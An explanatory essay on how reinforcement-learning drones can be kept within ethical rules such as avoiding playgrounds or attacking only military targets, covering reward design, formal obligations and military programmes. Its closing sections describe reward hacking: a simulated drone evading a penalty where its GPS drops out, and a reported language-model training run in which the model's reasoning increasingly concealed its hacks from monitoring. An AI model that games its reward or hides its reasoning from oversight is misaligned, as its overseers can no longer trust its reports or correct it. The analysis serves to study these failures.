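# Keeping reinforcement-learning drones within ethical guidelines in situations they were not trained for

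## How a drone learns from reward, and what the guidelines ask of it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score for the result, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that later actions earn a higher total score. Engineers use it to teach drones to hover, race and manoeuvre in air combat, mostly in simulation, where a crash does no damage. A drone trained this way ends up doing whatever earned the highest total score in training.

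Legislators, armed forces and operators write ethical guidelines for drones in ordinary words for other people to follow, such as "do not endanger bystanders" or "attack only military targets". Someone who understands such a rule can apply it to a case its writers never imagined, but a program trained by reward does not understand the rule. A drone in service will eventually meet conditions that its training left out. Keeping it within the guideline then is partly an engineering problem and partly a matter of deciding what the guideline means.

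### States, actions and points

The agent is the learned program that chooses the drone's actions. At each moment the drone and its surroundings are in some state, which might include the drone's position, its speed and the wind. The agent picks an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The policy is the rule, fixed by training, for choosing an action based on what the agent observes. If the chances of reaching each next state depend only on the present state and the action, and not on how the drone got there, the setup is a Markov decision process. A designer defines one by listing the states, the actions, the probabilities that link them and the reward.

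Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a small process of this kind. A drone must carry a heart for transplant across a map of squares to a hospital, in high wind. It gains 10 points for reaching the hospital and loses 1 on any other square. Each move succeeds 70% of the time; otherwise the drone slips in a direction the agent did not choose. The quickest route passes over a children's playground, where an accident with biohazardous cargo would be especially bad.

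In a simpler version, the drone has two routes to the hospital. It earns 10 points for arriving and loses 1 for each move. The direct route takes 6 moves, with a 10% chance that the wind blows the drone over the playground. The detour takes 10 moves and avoids that risk. If the drone is blown over the playground, it loses no extra points and still arrives in 6 moves.

| Route | Moves | Chance of straying over the playground | Points |
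|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6 | 10% | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Detour | 10 | 0% | 10 − 10 = 0 |

The route lengths and the 10% figure in the simpler version are invented. Its risk-free detour is also a simplification, because in the original no policy avoids the playground with a probability above 99.8%.

Suppose the agent starts with no knowledge, tries each route a few times and averages the total points each one earns. The direct route always earns 4 and the detour earns 0, so the agent learns to fly direct. Over a hundred deliveries, the drone earns 400 points and strays over the playground about ten times. Longer training would not correct this, because the flights over the playground earn the same 4 points as the others.

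### The reward of a real drone

Real flight controllers use longer reward formulas, but the principle is the same. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (Saj, Vemuri and colleagues, 2026) describes policies trained for a 31.5-gram quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Fifty times a second, the agent receives a reading of 22 numbers that describe the drone's distance from its target position, its orientation, speed and rotation, and the agent's own previous action. Because sensors lag, a single reading does not fully describe the drone's state, so Saj and colleagues give the agent the last 32 readings together, which cover a little over half a second of flight. The agent outputs four numbers, a total thrust and three rates of rotation, and a conventional controller on the drone turns these into motor commands.

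If one leaves out some smaller penalties for pointing the wrong way and for jerky commands, the reward at each step is

r = 4 − 30d² − 3v² − 0.5ω² − 100 (the last term only after a crash)

where d is the distance from the target in metres, v the speed and ω the rate of rotation. A drone that hovers perfectly still earns 4 points a step. One that sits 10 centimetres off target loses 0.3 of a point, and at about 37 centimetres the distance penalty wipes out the whole bonus. "Crash" has a special meaning here: the drone has gone beyond a boundary of 0.6 metres, whether or not it has hit anything. Even in a formula this small, a word from ordinary language has already become a measurement that only roughly matches it.

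Training aims at the expected sum of rewards over the flight, with later rewards counting for less:

J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

E is the average over chance events. The discount factor γ is 0.99 here, so a point that arrives one second later, after fifty steps, counts for about 0.61 of a point now. A perfect five-second hover, the longest flight in training, is worth about 368 discounted points. A crash subtracts 100 points and ends the flight, so the drone also loses whatever it would still have earned. In the delivery example γ is 1, so a point counts the same whenever it arrives.

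The policy is a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Saj and colleagues ran 8,192 simulated drones in parallel and adjusted the parameters with a common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation. After each batch of flights, the algorithm compares the rewards that followed an action with what a second network had predicted for that situation. It makes the action more likely in that situation if the rewards were higher than predicted, and less likely if they were lower. A cap keeps each adjustment small, and over many repetitions the drones progress from random twitching to steady flight.

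Much of the method's appeal is that designers can reward a result without knowing how to produce it or telling the agent how to fly. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which drones rewarded only for finishing a lap before an opponent developed fast flight and racing tactics that no one had specified. An agent with this freedom can also learn behavior that its designers would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

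### Why training settles only what it visited

The algorithm adjusts the policy using only states that a simulated drone has reached. But the policy is a formula, so it produces an action for any input. The action is usually sensible in states close to those the drone reached. In states further away, training has never corrected the action, which is a by-product of adjustments the algorithm made for other situations.

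Saj and colleagues tested a real drone outside its training conditions. They trained a basic policy in ideal simulated conditions, then attached extra weight to the middle of the aircraft and had it hold position. Its typical error was 7.4 centimetres with no added weight, 8.9 with 7.5% more mass, 10.1 with 15% and 16.0 with 25%. Adding eight grams was enough to double the error. The policy had trained at only one weight, so it produced too little thrust and the heavier drone sank below its target position. Performance declined gradually, which is typical of small departures from training and somewhat reassuring for engineers.

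Varied training helps a drone only with the kinds of variation its designers included. In *REFORMA*, Hsu, Meng and colleagues trained an ordinary policy on simulated drones of differing mass, arm length and drag, then interfered with its commands in flight, which had not happened in training. Its hovering score fell from 0.90 without interference to 0.59 under random interference, and to 0.19 when a second learned program chose the interference to do the most harm.

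Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions an agent is trained in and those it is used in. An out-of-distribution situation is a single situation unlike those the agent was trained on. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. If strong gusts were rare in training but happen daily where the drone now works, the distribution has shifted, even though the drone was trained on gusts like these. A drone working in the same general conditions it was trained in may still meet something that was absent from training, such as a kite string.

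A situation can also be new without being out-of-distribution. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) produced a single policy from 1,000 simulated quadrotors and tested it on ten real ones. Nine of these were new to the policy, but Eschmann and colleagues count them as in-distribution because their thrust-to-weight ratios, motor delays and similar properties fell within the training range. They treated a drone with a flexible frame as out-of-distribution, along with one whose thrust-to-weight ratio was more than twice the highest in training.

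That is a sound way to measure familiarity if the question is whether the drone will stay in the air. It is much less useful for an ethical guideline, because a drone can fly flawlessly in conditions that are familiar by every engineering measure and still be somewhere it should not be. Its thrust-to-weight ratio, for example, is the same over a playground full of children as over an empty field. None of the 22 numbers in Saj and colleagues' controller describes the ground or anyone on it, so the two places are the same state for that agent.

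Learned quadrotor controllers typically do all their training beforehand and stay fixed in use, according to *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026). A drone that meets a surprise in flight therefore normally has to handle it with its current policy, though the next version may be trained on what happened.

### Which drones learn this way

Low-level flight control is the best-documented use of reinforcement learning in drones. The experiments of Saj and of Eschmann are examples, but they are research, and Eschmann and colleagues note that hand-tuned conventional controllers are still the most widely used. A delivery drone flying today may not use any reinforcement learning, and the one in the delivery example is hypothetical in this respect. Performance is most advanced in racing, where *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles,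 Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) reports that learned policies have beaten a five-time Swiss champion.

The clearest case in air combat is Centaur, an agent from the European defence company Helsing. It learned by self-play reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises against versions of itself. In May and June 2025 it controlled a Swedish Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea in mock engagements beyond visual range against a second Gripen with a human pilot (Helsing, 2025). The Gripen's maker, Saab, has since described its own agents. It has tested them on the same type of aircraft for about two years, and its training programme produces reinforcement-learning agents and also develops large language models, according to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026). Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* describes the family of agents as using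 various AI techniques, so not every Saab flight necessarily used reinforcement learning. The Gripen is a crewed fighter, but Saab intends the agents for uncrewed aircraft as well. In October 2026 Saab's head of advanced programmes told journalists that the agents were ready for operational deployment and that the only hold-up was the customer's ability to absorb them.

There is less evidence for groups of drones. *Flying by Inference* (2026) lists cooperative pursuit, area coverage and surveillance as tasks to which researchers have applied reinforcement learning, and names missions outside the training distribution as an open challenge. *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports good results for two simulated drones in a test scenario not seen in training. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly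 in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, November 2026) reports that Shield AI's Hivemind software flew several real uncrewed combat aircraft in formation. But conventional control can also hold a formation, so the flight is not evidence that Hivemind learned from reward.

Target selection appears to rest on image recognition in most reported cases, although weapons makers publish little about training, so the proportion is hard to establish. To train a recogniser, people label thousands of images as "tank", "truck" or "tree". The recogniser proposes its own label for each, and an algorithm adjusts it to reduce the mismatch between the two. Its guesses do not affect which picture comes next. A reinforcement-learning agent has no right answers to copy and instead gets points after it acts. Its actions also determine what it observes next, and therefore what it can learn from.

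Recognisers and agents also fail differently. A recogniser misnames an unfamiliar vehicle, while an agent in an unfamiliar place can competently carry out a whole course of action that nobody wanted. One drone may contain both, with the recogniser's label among the numbers the agent observes, so a wrong name can lead to a well-executed wrong action. The distinction matters a good deal to accident investigators because better pictures might fix the misnaming but would not help the delivery drone, whose agent would still take the direct route even with a perfect view of the playground.

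### What three guidelines leave to a person

"Do not endanger people below" is both wider and narrower than a ban on flying over playgrounds. It covers a crowded market that appears on no map, but arguably not the playground at three in the morning. It also doesn't specify how much danger is too much. Every flight over a town carries some risk, so a drone allowed none would stay on the ground. Someone has to decide whether a 10% chance of straying over the playground is acceptable, and whether the answer changes when a patient is waiting for the heart. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe this as a moral conflict between the hospital's patients and third parties. A human dispatcher would probably send the drone the long way round on an ordinary day and might hesitate when the need was desperate. The 4 points that separate the routes reflect none of that reasoning, because they measure only moves.

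To follow the guideline "Attack only military targets", a drone must judge what a thing is used for, which its appearance may not reveal. The same model of lorry can carry ammunition or flour. Under the law of war, a civilian building can become a military objective when soldiers use it, and can lose that status when they leave. A recogniser can therefore identify a lorry confidently and correctly without establishing whether it is a military target. People can make part of this judgement in advance. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported on a Swedish drone that chose and hit a target by itself but relied on a map that a human had drawn. Such a map can record human judgement only about the world as it was when someone drew it, so it would not change if a family sheltered in a marked building an hour later.

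"Abort when in doubt" seems to be the guideline best suited to unfamiliar situations, but it is perhaps the hardest to teach a drone. A pilot often senses that something is off before working out what it is, if they ever do. A policy produces its four numbers whether the state is familiar or strange, and nothing in them indicates doubt. "Abort" is also vague. It might mean hovering, turning back or landing at once, and landing at once is the worst of the three for a drone that the wind has just pushed over a playground. Someone must also choose how much doubt should trigger an abort, because a drone that aborts at every odd shadow will never deliver the hearts it carries.

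In the Centaur flights, people still made these judgements. A safety pilot in the Gripen could take back control at any time, and the agent's firing cues went to the pilot. A drone has nobody on board to take back control or receive the cues.

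## Writing the guideline so that a machine can check it

A program can check a guideline only after people have made the judgements that the guideline leaves open. Engineers, ideally with lawyers and the people who might get hurt, first choose the concept that matters, such as "playground", "civilian" or "excessive harm". They then choose something the drone can measure to represent that concept, and set a threshold. They also decide what the drone should do when it cannot satisfy every rule at once. The result is a constraint, meaning a limit on a measured quantity, which never quite matches the original guideline.

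### The playground rule

In the delivery example, the guideline is "do not endanger people below", and the engineers choose "playground" as the concept. A drone has no sensor for danger, but satellite navigation gives its position to within a few metres. The engineers can therefore draw the playground's outline on a map and count a violation whenever the drone is inside it. They need a margin around the outline because a dropped parcel keeps moving forward as it falls. Ignoring air resistance, a parcel dropped from 60 metres by a drone flying at 10 metres a second lands about 3.5 seconds later, some 35 metres further on.

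The cost is now easy to compute, because it is 1 for a flight that enters the outline and 0 for one that does not. But it penalises a flight over an empty playground and ignores a school sports day in the next field. A camera that counts people would catch the sports day but miss children under trees, and it would do worse at dusk. The engineers have to decide which of these mistakes to accept.

Suppose the guideline requires the drone to avoid the playground on at least 75% of flights, the figure that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use in their experiments. The direct route avoids it on 90% of flights, so the rule changes nothing. At 95% the direct route fails, but the agent can choose between the two routes at random with equal probability, which cuts the chance of straying to 5% per flight and earns 2 points on average. Only a threshold of 100% forces the detour every time, and in the original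 windy map no policy can reach 100%.

A percentage per flight also doesn't show how risk accumulates over many flights. Over ten deliveries, the direct route carries a 65% chance of at least one pass over the playground. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, concede that such thresholds can look arbitrary, but reply that engineers often derive them from component failure rates and a broader safety argument about what is acceptable. Engineers can use failure rates to estimate how often a motor will stop, but not to decide how much risk to a child is acceptable to save a transplant patient ten minutes.

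The engineers still have to plan for cases where the rule conflicts with an urgent delivery. If a storm closes the detour while a patient is waiting, a rule without exceptions keeps the heart on the ground. Letting a dispatcher raise the permitted risk to 10% in a declared emergency seems reasonable, but the engineers have to write that exception in advance.

### Distinction and proportionality

The law of war's rule of distinction requires armed forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. For a drone, the usual stand-in for "civilian" or "combatant" is an image recogniser's label, with a confidence score. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a rule for vehicles. A detection counts if its confidence is above 0.35, and the drone passes if it detects the vehicle in at least half of the camera frames that show it. Before engaging a target,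 the simulated quadrotor also needed views from several angles and the same label in consecutive frames.

Thresholds like these depend on where the drone is. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) describes an imaginary weapon whose recogniser finds 75% of targets and 92% of non-combatants. Suppose it labels every non-combatant it misses as a target. Among 100 targets and 100 non-combatants, it flags 75 targets and 8 non-combatants, so about nine in ten of the things it flags are targets. In a town with 100 targets and 1,000 non-combatants, the same error rates lead it to flag 75 targets and 80 non-combatants, so more than half of those it flags are non-combatants.

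Even a correct label, such as "soldier", "civilian" or "lorry", does not settle whether the drone may lawfully attack. A soldier who has surrendered is still in uniform but is no longer a lawful target, and civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. A camera can capture some of the evidence, such as raised hands, but it is much less likely to show whether a man with a radio is directing artillery or speaking to his family.

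Proportionality is even harder to encode. The rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. To apply it, a program needs an estimate of the harm, an estimate of the advantage and a rule for how much harm a given advantage justifies. Military doctrine has a threshold for the harm, called the non-combatant casualty value. A strike expected to cause more civilian casualties than this needs approval from higher up. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) draws on this value to test language models in simulated military decisions, and examines their tolerance for civilian harm separately from their obedience to legal targeting norms. But the threshold doesn't account for military advantage. Five expected civilian deaths might be excessive if the target is one lorry but lawful if it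 is a headquarters.

Akay and colleagues tackle the rate of exchange. They score their weapon in two scenarios on "force protection", which stands for military advantage, and on "proportionality". The first scenario scores 15 and 4, the second 8 and 10. A weighted sum then determines which scenario suits the weapon better. They try three formulas for the weights:

| How the formula sets the weights | Weight on proportionality | First scenario | Second scenario |
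|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the simulated results | 46% | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Comparison of that spread between the two attributes | 50% | 9.50 | 9.00 |
| Disagreement between the results and an expert's estimates | 93% | 4.77 | 9.86 |

The third formula reverses the ranking, and Akay and colleagues take this as a reason to include human judgement. But the formula includes it in an odd way. It gives the most weight to the attribute on which the expert and the simulation disagree most, so if the expert had predicted the proportionality results exactly, proportionality would have had no weight. Akay and colleagues also assume that someone has already found an acceptable measure of proportionality and leave that measure to future work, so the calculation takes the most difficult part of the rule as an input. They nevertheless suggest that an autonomous weapon could use the method on board to decide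 whether to fire.

### An obligation in logic

The playground rule is simple enough to write exactly. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use deontic logic, a formal language that separates what an agent ought to do from what it does. Their obligation is

⊗[α s-stit: P≥0.75(¬◇playground)]

The innermost part, ◇playground, means that the drone enters the playground at some point, and ¬ negates this. P≥0.75 requires the drone to stay out of the playground with a probability of at least 0.75, whatever mixture of gusts it meets. The term "s-stit", short for "strategically sees to it that", makes the result depend on the policy of the agent, α. The symbol ⊗ means "ought".

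Under this unusual definition of "ought", the agent has an obligation if every policy that earns the highest expected reward fulfils it. The first check therefore tests whether the reward the designers set already leads to the conduct they want. A program works out the best policy, deletes every action that this policy would not take, and passes the rest to a model checker, software that calculates the probability of reaching a given state. In the delivery example, it would calculate a 10% chance of reaching the playground.

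If the policy fails the check, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas change the policy and keep the reward function as it is. They treat the policy as a list of probabilities, one for each action in each square of the map. Their program calculates how a small change in each probability would affect the chance of avoiding the playground, and adjusts the list until that chance reaches the threshold. It then adjusts the list to increase the reward, and returns to raising the chance whenever it drops below the threshold.

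Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object to subtracting points for flying over the playground because designers find rewards notoriously hard to tune, and the balance becomes more arbitrary as moral dilemmas accumulate. People who know nothing about the reward can read a written obligation and argue about it. And because the reward stays the same, the designers can see how much of it the drone gives up to meet the obligation. Makarova and Abbas also point to other researchers' results showing that no ordinary reward can express certain goals, including some written in a related logic. They suspect that this also holds for the logic used here, but nobody has proved it.

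In the windy-drone experiment, the policy with the highest reward scored 142 and almost never avoided the playground. (The scores are larger than in the delivery example because the drone keeps earning points while it stays at the hospital.) With a threshold of 75%, the adjusted policy scored almost 120. A variant that gave safety and reward equal weight at every step nearly always avoided the playground and scored just under 110. Raising avoidance from about 75% to near certainty therefore lowered the score by only about ten points, which a hospital might well accept. At the 75% setting, the chance of avoidance hovered around the threshold because the program gave up any extra safety to gain reward, so whoever sets such a threshold should not expect the drone to be much safer than it requires.

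Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also tested the method on 24 random grids where the agent did not know the rewards in advance. They forbade it to collect coins that were worth points, so its duty conflicted with its reward. The average chance of compliance rose towards the 75% threshold but levelled off below it. On a much larger model of a pole balanced on a cart, with 50,000 states, the checker took about 25 seconds per obligation. None of these experiments involved a real drone.

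The logic can also express what a drone should do after it fails to meet an obligation. In one test, the drone had to move to a checkpoint. If the wind pushed it north towards the playground, it then had to return to its starting square, with a probability of at least 60%, and try again. Conditional permission was harder to handle. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas considered letting the drone cross the playground if it visited a checkpoint where its cargo would undergo a safety inspection. The best policy that visited the checkpoint scored less than 40. It chose actions based only on the current square, so it could not switch to the quicker route after the inspection. Many human rules depend on what has already happened, such as whether someone has given a warning or permission, and designers would have to add that history to the state.

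The 2025 sequel by Makarova and Abbas keeps the policy compliant while improving it. Their program starts with a policy that meets the obligation and goes through the states one by one. In each state it considers only actions that keep the probability of compliance high enough, and it switches to one of them if that raises the expected reward. Makarova and Abbas prove that the process ends with a compliant policy that no single switch can improve, but that policy may still be poor. They tested the program on two models, with four and six states. In the six-state model it stopped at a policy worth 26, when the best compliant policy was worth 79. Occasional random choices among the permitted actions helped it get past such policies, but under a stricter obligation even the best setting found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs. The method does not yet handle conflicting rules, or an agent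 that observes only part of its situation, as every real drone does.

Both methods give guarantees about a model, and the real site may differ from it. If the direct route strays over the playground on 10% of flights in the model, the checker will pass that route at a 75% threshold. If the wind at the real site pushes the drone over the playground on 30% of flights, the same policy breaks the rule, even though the proof is correct for the model.

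### When every option breaks a rule

Ranking the rules is one way to handle conflicts between them. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) does this for a prototype controller of an unmanned aircraft. Programmers wrote the controller by hand, so it has no reward and no training. It normally follows plans that obey the Rules of the Air. If no plan applies, or those it has tried do not work, it gets new ones from a separate planner. The planner labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate. The controller then picks the plan whose worst possible violation is least serious, and compares the other violations if there is a tie.

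In one scenario, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off. Turning left risks damage to the aircraft and the runway lights, turning right risks hitting a member of staff, and carrying straight on risks hitting a crewed aircraft. The controller turns left. In another, the aircraft is low on fuel and has no safe landing site, and the controller chooses an empty public road over a field with people in it. For a third scenario, in which an intruder flies erratically, Dennis and colleagues used a model checker to prove that the controller broke a rule only if every untried plan would break one at least as serious.

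The ranking depends only on whether a plan might violate a concern, not on how likely or how bad the violation is. A remote risk of hitting a person therefore outweighs the certain loss of the aircraft. In the delivery example, a controller that ranked the playground above the patient would always take the detour, however desperate the patient's condition, and one with the opposite ranking would always fly direct.

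More elaborate ethical theories do not remove the problem. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, wrote three of them as formulas and applied them to a drone dilemma. A military drone is flying to destroy a missile launcher that threatens its own side's ammunition factory. Before the drone arrives, the launcher fires at a supply shed close to civilians. The drone can block the missile, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory exposed. It can instead continue and destroy the launcher, but then the missile harms the civilians.

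| Formalised theory | Block the missile | Destroy the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, with no ranking of people and goods | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Utilitarian, with people ranked above goods | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Deontological (judges the act and ignores its results) | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Doctrine of double effect | Unacceptable | Depends on how one compares harms with benefits |

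The doctrine of double effect permits an act with bad side effects if the act itself is not wrong, the harm is not the means to the good result, and the harm is proportionate. Blocking the missile fails the second condition because destroying the drone is the means of saving the civilians. Few people would object to sacrificing a machine, and Bonnemains and colleagues themselves ask whether one should expect it.

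Whether destroying the launcher is acceptable depends on how the proportionality rule is written. Bonnemains and colleagues assume that harm to the civilians is proportionate to saving the factory but not to keeping the drone intact. If a harm has to be proportionate to only one benefit, saving the factory makes the attack acceptable. If it has to be proportionate to every benefit, the attack is unacceptable because of the drone. Oddly, this second version would allow the attack if the drone's survival did not count as a benefit. A programmer could choose between the two versions in one line of code without noticing that the decision concerns civilian lives.

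### Scoring ethical difficulty

The largest recent attempt to quantify such judgements is ASIMOV, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It aims to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, and the programme manager admitted, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". One contract went to the University of New South Wales (UNSW), where Akay and colleagues work. A professor from the university's humanities school leads the team, which includes engineers, lawyers and psychologists (UNSW, 2025).

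REBAR, a benchmark by Diller and colleagues, gives an idea of what the programme may produce. DARPA funded it, and two of the companies behind it, Kitware and Duality, are partners in ASIMOV, according to Duality AI (2025). Diller and colleagues start from five principles for military AI, such as "responsible" and "governable", and break them down into 135 things that a simulator can record, each with a difficulty from 0 to 100. In their vehicle-recognition example, the difficulty depends on the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude, and the easiest of these four conditions determines the score.

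These factors measure how hard it is to see, which is only part of acting ethically from the air. A clear view of a wounded soldier beside an ammunition truck would get a low difficulty score, even though the ethical decision is hard. Also, if the drone fails an item, the item drops out of its difficulty score and only lowers a separate confidence figure. In a worked example, a drone that passes every item scores 30 with 100% confidence. When it fails the easiest item, its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to 66%, so someone who looked only at the score would think the drone had improved.

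In their benchmark, Diller and colleagues ran a simulated quadrotor through 215 set-ups that varied the number of civilians and their distances. They describe its program as a simple search-and-report algorithm and do not mention reinforcement learning. The drone was good at telling bystanders from adversaries and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets with civilians close by, even in easy scenes. They conclude that it should not operate where bystanders are likely. Although the drone had recognised the civilians, nothing in its program made their presence count against marking the target.

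### Unlisted cases and unreliable eyes

A written rule covers only the situations its writers thought of. Dennis and colleagues assume that the designer knows every context in advance. In their prototype, the contexts are phases of flight, such as taxiing and landing. They suggest that in an unknown context, the place might have a program that gives the aircraft a description of what would count as harming people there, but they leave this to future work.

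Another approach is to search for the gaps beforehand. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) starts with a rule for robots and uses a language model to generate a situation that challenges it, then to amend the rule so that it covers more. Applied to the playground rule, this method might well turn up the sports day, and perhaps a funeral or a street market. But it can find only situations that a language model can generate, and a broader rule such as "avoid gatherings of vulnerable people" is harder for a machine to check than an outline on a map.

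Even a complete rule works only if the drone notices that it applies. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, write missions as flow charts that military commanders can read. Each stage can end in success, failure or an imminent breach of an ethical constraint, which can send the decision to a human commander. Software can then prove that no path through the mission violates a constraint. The proof assumes that the vehicle can recognise an imminent breach, so it does not cover what the vehicle does after missing one. For example, a vehicle whose recogniser was never trained on snow-covered playgrounds may continue along the "no breach" branch when it is about to violate a constraint.

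These are serious weaknesses, but a trained policy with no written rule has most of them too, and they are harder to find among its parameters. Bonnemains and colleagues argue that formal rules do not remove subjective choices but do show where they are. In the paper by Dennis and colleagues, for example, the text on brake failure ranks a collision with a crewed aircraft as the worst outcome, but the printed code reverses the ranking. A controller that used the printed ranks would steer into the other aircraft. Anyone who compares the text with the code can spot the mistake in a minute and correct it by changing four numbers.

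## Training the guideline in, as a penalty or as a limit

Once engineers have chosen a cost to measure, they have to train the agent to keep it low. They can subtract points from the reward for each violation, or they can keep the cost separate and have the training algorithm hold it below a limit. Most research on ethical behaviour has changed the reward. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024), a review of papers published before January 2024, lists 22 that did so and only three that used constrained or "safe" reinforcement learning.

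### A fine for entering the playground

Suppose the engineers subtract P points whenever the delivery drone enters the playground. The direct route earns 4 points before the penalty, which applies on 10% of flights, so its average value is 4 − 0.1P. The detour is still worth 0, so the drone takes it only if P is more than 40. With a penalty of 20, the direct route is worth 2 points and the drone learns to fly direct as before, but with a penalty of 50, the direct route is worth −1 and the drone takes the detour.

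If a new tower block lengthens the detour from 10 moves to 14, the detour is worth −4, while the direct route is still worth −1. If the engineers then retrain the drone, or if it replans its own route using the same rewards, it will fly direct again, even though the playground and the children have not changed. The fine would have to exceed 80 to prevent this. Calmer weather has a similar effect. If the wind blows the drone off course on only 5% of direct flights, a fine of 50 leaves the direct route worth 1.5 points, which is more than the original detour.

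A penalty makes the drone weigh the risk of straying against the length of the detour. At 50 points, it will take up to five extra moves to avoid a 10% risk of straying, and no more. That trade-off may be reasonable when a patient cannot wait. But a guideline against endangering people below doesn't usually make an exception when the detour is more than five moves longer, and whoever chose the number 50 may not have realised that they were creating one.

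A penalty can also be so large that the drone never flies. In the original windy map, even the most careful policy enters the playground on about 0.2% of flights. A penalty of 10,000 points would subtract 20 points per flight on average, twice what the drone earns for arriving, so a drone that could stay at the depot would do so.

Designers mostly find these numbers by trial and error. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, ask why a medical delivery drone should lose 10 points for a minute's delay rather than 50. They cite a survey of self-driving research that found collision penalties ranging from 10 points to 1,000. They also cite an experiment in which experts needed four attempts on average to write a good reward for a 16-square grid.

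Rigley and colleagues then tested hand-set rewards on three simulated drone tasks, with five maps for each. In one task, a drone crosses a game reserve and should avoid scaring the animals. The programmer tried penalties of 10 and 50 points for driving wildlife away, but the drone often did so anyway. The discount factor probably explains some of this. In the first version, the drone earned 100 points for arriving and lost 10 for a disturbance, and each extra step reduced the value of arriving by a tenth. Close to the destination, a two-step detour around a herd could therefore lose the drone 19 points, nearly twice the penalty. The best hand-set version had a penalty of 50 points and a reward of only 10 for arriving.

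Rigley and colleagues propose calculating the reward from a model that specialists already use. For the game reserve, they used a standard ecological model of predators and prey, and the drone trained with it disturbed no wildlife on any of the five maps. The advantage was smaller in other tasks. The best hand-set reward did just as well in a defibrillator delivery, and some hand-set rewards did better in a disaster-relief task. With an established model, the programmer doesn't have to invent numbers for the reward, but the method only works where such a model exists, and it is hard to think of one for playgrounds.

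Designers of drone rewards often vary the penalty with distance. In *Safe and Economical UAV Trajectory Planning in Low-Altitude Airspace*, a 2025 paper on urban flight, the drone loses nothing while it keeps a safe distance from a no-fly zone. Closer in, the penalty grows steadily and reaches its full value at a minimum distance. This warns the agent before it commits a violation, which makes learning easier. But the penalty applies at every time step, so duration matters as well as distance. If the full penalty is 50 points and a drone halfway between the two distances loses 25, then a drone that skirts the zone at that halfway distance for ten steps loses 250 points. A drone that cuts across the zone in three steps loses 150, plus whatever it loses on the approach.

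A limit described as a hard constraint may also be trained in as a penalty. *Threat-Aware Energy-Efficient Deployment for Dynamic UAV Networks* (2026) makes avoiding threat zones a hard constraint in its mathematical problem, then explains that the learning algorithm handles it through a penalty in the reward. A separate procedure keeps the drones' planned positions outside the zones, but someone who read only the problem statement would wrongly think that the learned flight paths could never enter them.

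Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to avoid listing forbidden actions. They assume that people mostly behave ethically whatever else they are doing. Their agent receives a penalty for favouring an action that people almost never take in the same situation. If it neglects an action that people nearly always take, a bonus for that action steers the agent towards it. In one test, a robot crosses a room to fetch milk while 16 babies lie on the floor, five of them crying. The task reward depends only on the milk and the number of steps. With the added penalties and bonuses, the robot learned to avoid the quiet babies and comfort the crying ones.

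The "human" data, however, came from a program that moved at random while following Wu and Lin's own rules about babies 95% of the time, so they still had to write the rules down. A delivery company would need records of careful pilots flying near playgrounds, including on days when something unusual was happening.

### When the fine follows the detector

All these penalties depend on what a computer has recorded. Gaps in that record are an obvious opportunity for reward hacking, which means earning the reward as written in a way its designers did not intend.

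The program might penalize the delivery drone only when satellite navigation places it inside the playground's outline, and record no violation when the signal drops out. If the simulator includes signal loss near tall buildings, the agent may stumble on a path beside a tower block where the receiver loses its signal for a few seconds, just as the drone crosses the playground. The drone then avoids the penalty and earns the full 4 points. The agent doesn't need to plan this, because the algorithm makes actions more likely when good scores follow them.

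Raising the penalty would not stop unrecorded crossings, because each is worth 4 points whether the penalty is 50 or 50,000, and so always scores higher than the detour. A higher penalty does help when crossings are recorded. If a drone keeps flying direct under a penalty of 20, the records show it, and a penalty of 50 corrects it. A camera that counts people has similar gaps, since the agent could learn to approach from an angle where trees hide them. Even a penalty for harming the drone's operator covers only one way of avoiding an order to stop.

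Google has measured what happens when training puts pressure on the evidence of what a model has done. In a small language-model training run that was not part of any product, the training also acted on the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Over the course of training, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these figures from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

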